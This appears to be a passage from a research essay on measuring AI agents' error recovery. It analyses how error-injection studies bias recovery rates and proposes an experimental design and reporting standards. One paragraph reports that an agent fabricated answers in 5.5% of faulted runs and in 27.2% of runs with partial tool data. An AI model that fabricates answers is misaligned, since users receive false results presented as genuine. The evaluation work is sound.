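An injection study has its own shares, qₖ, and its own rates, r′ₖ, so it measures R′ = Σₖ qₖ r′ₖ. The bias is

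R′ − R = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) rₖ + Σₖ qₖ (r′ₖ − rₖ).

The first sum is the composition bias, which comes from the mix of error types. The second is the bias within types. Each can be positive or negative, so two large biases can cancel and give a study roughly the right rate.

### Composition bias

Execution errors caused 19.1% of the failures that Hu and colleagues collected from desktop agents, but made up an estimated 71.2% of the injected errors in GUI-Reflection. To illustrate the effect with invented rates, assume that an agent recovers from 60% of execution errors and 20% of all others, whatever their source.

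- With the injected mix, it recovers from 0.712 × 60% + 0.288 × 20% ≈ 48.5% of errors.
- With the natural mix, it recovers from 0.191 × 60% + 0.809 × 20% ≈ 27.6%.

The agent recovers equally well in both cases. With two error types, the composition bias is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in recovery rates, here 0.521 × 40 ≈ 20.8 points. The bias is zero if either difference is zero.

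The natural mix of errors differs somewhat from the mix in use, because Hu and colleagues' failures include only errors that the agent left unrepaired (selection on failure). Under the assumed rates, the agent would leave 40% of execution errors and 80% of other errors unrepaired. If all unrepaired errors were equally likely to be collected, execution errors would make up about 32% of the errors in use, and the true recovery rate would be about 33%.

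A collection of natural errors can also have an unrepresentative mix by design. Dokme and colleagues balanced the kinds of error they selected and warn that their dataset doesn't show how often agents make errors. The table covers the errors with a known fix in one of their three environments, where agents carry out a series of scripted requests. The last row shows what the rates would be if the three kinds were equally common.

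| Kind of error | Runs | Corrected without help | Corrected with repair guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted change elsewhere | 156 | 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Wrong item or record | 48 | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| Wrong value | 24 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| All, as sampled | 228 | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| All, equally weighted | – | 7.2% | 22.6% |

Equal weights raise the recovery rate without help but lower it with guidance, so the direction of a composition bias can depend on what researchers measure. The figures for wrong values are imprecise because they come from only two errors, each given to 12 models.

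The choice of environment faults can bias results in the same way. Kaynar and colleagues found that the agent built on DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of all runs with a fault, but in 27.2% of runs where a tool returned partial data. A test that used only partial-data faults would make the agent look about five times as prone to fabrication.

### Reweighting

If researchers know how common each type is in ordinary runs, they can replace the study's shares with the natural ones:

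R̂ = Σₖ pₖ r′ₖ.

In the desktop example, this changes the estimate from 48.5% to 27.6%. It also makes the estimate slightly less precise. With 100 injected errors, the standard error rises from about 5 points to 6, because most of the weight is now on the 29 errors that were not execution errors.

Researchers may even want an unrepresentative mix. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example from testing automatic graders. If 2% of the items in use are defective, a representative sample of 100 contains two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 items from each category gives a more precise detection rate for defects, but its overall average needs reweighting.

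Reweighting can't provide a recovery rate for a type of error that the study never injected. Termination errors caused 23.5% of the failures in Hu and colleagues' study, and some of them, such as running out of steps, are hard to inject. If a study injects no termination errors, the overall recovery rate could lie anywhere in a range 23.5 points wide. In EvoUndo, 180 of the 197 natural errors fitted none of the injected types. Even with a 97.5% repair rate on the rest, the overall rate could be anything from about 8% to nearly 100%.

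Reweighting also fails if the agent recovers at different rates from natural and injected errors of the same type. Wu and colleagues wrote a script that could reproduce over 95% of real multiplication errors, yet Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the script's errors and only 40% of real ones. No choice of weights for the six types of scripted error would predict a drop that large. But part of the drop probably came from training the model on the script's errors.

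Narrower error types may reduce the mismatch, but each contains fewer cases. Hu and colleagues divide their four categories into 12 types, splitting execution errors into wrong controls (7.3% of failures), actions that miss the right target (6.0%), and wrong text or settings (5.8%). The rarest of the 12, misunderstanding the task's objective, accounts for 3.9%, or about 24 of 619 failures across six agents, which is too few to estimate a reliable recovery rate for each agent.

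### When the cause of an error also hides it

Errors of the same type can differ in difficulty because of where they occur. Suppose half of an agent's steps are easy and half are hard. The agent errs on 1% of easy steps and would notice 90% of errors there. It errs on 20% of hard steps and would notice 30% of errors there. The table compares the agent's own errors over 2,000 steps with 200 errors that a researcher places at random.

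| | Easy steps | Hard steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The agent's own errors | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Own errors it notices | 9 | 60 | 69 (33%) |
| Injected errors | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Injected errors it notices | 90 | 30 | 120 (60%) |

The injection study nearly doubles the apparent rate of recognition, even if every error is a misread number and the agent treats injected errors exactly like its own. In general, let e be the chance of an error at a step and n the chance that the agent would notice one there. Random placement measures the average of n, written E[n], while natural errors give

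E[e·n] / E[e] = E[n] + Cov(e, n) / E[e].

The covariance is negative when the agent is worse at noticing errors on the steps where it makes more of them. Researchers can correct for this by resampling to estimate e, the agent's error rate at each step, and weighting each injected error by e. The correction works only if the agent is as likely to notice an injected error on a hard step as one of its own.

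Experiments on factual questions suggest that models are worse at detecting their own errors than planted ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. The model approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers also had it judge wrong answers it hadn't written. They measured detection with d′, which is zero for guessing and increases as the model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The d′ was 1.67 for the model's own answers, 2.57 for plausible planted errors, and 5.08 for planted errors unrelated to the question.

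Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated this effect from differences between models. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing its mistakes were, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the others', with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A model that would accept half of comparable wrong answers from others would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

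When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. This suggests that models miss many of their own errors when checking because they misread the image the same way again. A model may also find the questions it got wrong harder than the ones other models got wrong. An estimate of recovery in use should include that difference in difficulty.

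The source of an error may matter less for agents, because they can reopen a file or see the result of an action. In the AndroidFlux takeovers, agents were not clearly worse at recovering from their own errors, though the sample was small.

To recover, an agent must also repair the errors it recognizes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten terminal agents repaired an average of 49.36% of the errors that their own checks correctly exposed, ranging from 23.65% to 75.68%. If the imaginary agent repaired half of the errors it noticed at every step, its recovery rate would be about 16% on its own errors and 30% on the injected ones. If errors at hard steps are also harder to repair, the relative gap would be wider.

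### When injection makes an agent look worse

Injected errors can also be harder to recover from than natural ones. An implausible error is usually easier to notice. For example, a model can more easily reject "Banana" than "London" as the capital of France (*The Future of Facts*, 2026). But an implausible situation may be hard to repair. If a script edits the record so that the agent appears to have ordered the trophies before it opened the shop's website, the agent may waste its remaining steps looking for an explanation, or decide that the system is broken and stop. This failure is poor evidence about recovery in use because the agent could never have reached that situation by itself.

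An injection study also makes an agent look worse if it contains more unrepairable errors than the agent meets in use. In Dokme and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1-sol with repair guidance completed 27% of all the recoveries it attempted, but 54% of those where the team had found a fix. No model corrected an error that the researchers had proved impossible to fix.

Many natural errors are also immediately obvious. A click on the wrong button may open the wrong window, which the agent sees in its next screenshot. In the desktop runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents that visibly noticed an error and repaired it usually noticed it after about one step, and 73.3% of those repairs took at most two more steps. These figures leave out errors that the agents never repaired. Still, a study that injects only silent errors, such as a wrong number in a saved file, would miss many errors that agents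 fix easily.

The scoring can make injected faults look more harmful than they are. Kraishan compared the final states of runs with and without a fault. Agents vary so much that two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a missing tool matched a fault-free run 39.9% of the time, but timeouts, changed data formats and corrupted values had no clear effect. Without the comparison between fault-free runs, a reader might blame the faults for every run that ended differently.

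### When rankings survive

An injection study can rank agents correctly even if its recovery rate for every agent is wrong. If all agents face the same errors and one recovers more often from every type of error, that agent will rank first whatever the mix of types. The ranking can depend on the mix if different agents are better at recovering from different types.

Suppose agent A recovers from 70% of execution errors and 10% of other errors, while agent B recovers from 50% and 25%. A leads by 52.7% to 42.8% with the injected desktop mix, but B leads by 29.8% to 21.5% with the natural mix. B leads whenever execution errors make up less than about 43% of the total.

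Even within one error type, injected text may bias some agents' recovery rates more than others', which could distort a ranking. In the prefill experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about a third of planted reasoning, while four other models flagged almost none. If detecting foreign text makes an agent check its work, a test with planted reasoning would favour Claude.

Even a correct ranking of agents on shared errors doesn't show which recover best in use, and testing each agent on its own errors doesn't compare their skill fairly. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models on a set of maths problems. The most accurate model corrected only 17% of its own errors, while the other two corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times that share. The researchers suggest that stronger models make "deeper" errors. But the most accurate model made only 30 errors, of which it corrected five. If its true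 rate were 28%, like the others', it would correct five or fewer about 12% of the time by chance.

There is better evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models more often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which other models easily reject. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to difficult maths problems. All three found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the models that wrote them. Gemini and GPT-5 both did worst on Gemini's errors, so Gemini's difficulty with them may not come from a blind spot for its own work.

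The choice of score can also change how models rank. In the environment with scripted requests, Dokme and colleagues found that, with repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol corrected more errors than Gemma-4-31B (43% versus 30%) but completed fewer recoveries (19% versus 24%). There were only 37 errors, so the difference in completed recoveries is two cases.

### The case for injection

Despite these biases, injected errors are easier to study because the researcher already knows which step is wrong and what the correct step was. With natural errors, people have to work this out. Hu and colleagues needed ten annotators to label the agent failures in their study. Their whole project, including tests and training, also used about $16,500 of paid model calls and 9,300 hours of GPU time.

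Injection also makes rare errors available to researchers. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps and 3.9% of its errors are of a particular type, that type occurs on average about once every 2,600 steps. For this reason, Guan and colleagues use injection to control the variety and difficulty of the errors in ParaRecover.

A third advantage is that every agent can face the same error under the same conditions. Researchers can then compare agents error by error, which removes the variation caused by some errors being harder than others. They can also run the same task without the error, as Kraishan did. Woo and colleagues went further in their study of tool failures by setting their plans before collecting data. They also used software that reproduces a model's output exactly, so when they changed how the model received an error message, any difference in its next action had to come from that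 change.

Natural errors also allow paired comparisons, once researchers have collected them. In *PivotOPD* (2026), four versions of a model faced the same 72 mistakes, eight times each. The original version recovered in 8.3% of attempts and a version with standard training in 20.3%. The training raised the recovery rate on 20 mistakes, lowered it on 4 and left 48 unchanged. If the training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur only about 0.15% of the time. Counting all 576 attempts per version as independent would exaggerate the precision, because the eight attempts at a mistake tend to have similar results. Dokme and colleagues avoid this by treating all the runs on a task as one unit when they calculate margins of error.

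### A design that separates the factors

To find out why recovery rates differ, researchers would need to independently vary who produced the error, who appears to have produced it, and where it occurs. A model's only record of its earlier steps is the history, so an error's origin can affect recovery only by changing what the history contains, such as which mistake was made, how it is worded, or the reasoning that led to it.

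An experiment could work as follows:

1. Record runs by the tested agent and choose steps where a mistake would change the environment, such as setting the quantity in the trophy order.
2. Resample each step many times to estimate how often the agent gets it wrong. Choose some steps where it often errs and some where it rarely does.
3. At each step, collect three errors: one that the tested agent made, one that another agent made and one that a researcher or script wrote. Match them by type and by what it takes to undo them.
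4. Carry out each wrong action, so that the environment and the history agree, and let the run continue for the same number of steps before the takeover.
5. Present each history both as the tested agent's own work and as another agent's, keeping the text and the number of messages the same.
6. Have the agent continue several times without a warning. Include runs with no error and runs with a correct step in the style of each source.

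Two positions, three origins and two apparent authors give 12 conditions. To check whether the errors are equally hard to repair, researchers could tell the agent exactly what went wrong in a separate set of runs. If it then repairs errors from all three origins equally often, differences between origins in the main experiment probably come from how often the agent recognizes the errors.

Analysts could model the log-odds of recovery as a sum of effects for the agent, the task, and the error's origin, apparent author and position, plus their interactions. The interactions matter because attributing an error to the agent may have little effect unless the text also resembles the agent's own writing. Chen and colleagues varied the apparent author, but only for injected errors.

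The experiment would need more cases than most studies have used. The recovery matrix in AndroidFlux, for example, contains 65 errors. To detect a difference between recovery rates of 30% and 40% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 350 independent errors from each source. If they compare the two sources at the same steps and the outcomes differ in only 20% of pairs, about 155 pairs are enough.

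No study of agent recovery appears to have used this design. Jin and colleagues crossed the models that wrote answers with the models that judged them, but they studied single answers, injected no errors and always hid which model had written the answer. AndroidFlux crosses agents in a similar way and measures recovery, but it too uses only natural errors. Of the nine earlier recovery benchmarks that Dokme and colleagues compare with their own, they list only ParaRecover's errors as partly natural, and its published results don't separate natural errors from injected ones.

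### What a study should report

Even without such an experiment, researchers could make recovery rates easier to interpret by reporting:

- who made each error, and how often the tested agent makes the same error when it repeats that step
- the share of each error type, its recovery rate, and how common it is in ordinary runs
- how they chose the position of each error and the takeover depth
- how many errors have a known repair, how many are impossible to repair, and how many are uncertain
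- what the error changed, who appears to have made it, and how they rewrote the history
- recognition, repair and task completion as separate scores
- results for the same tasks without an error, and for correct steps in the same style as the errors
- the number of attempts allowed, and margins of error that treat repeated runs on a task as related.
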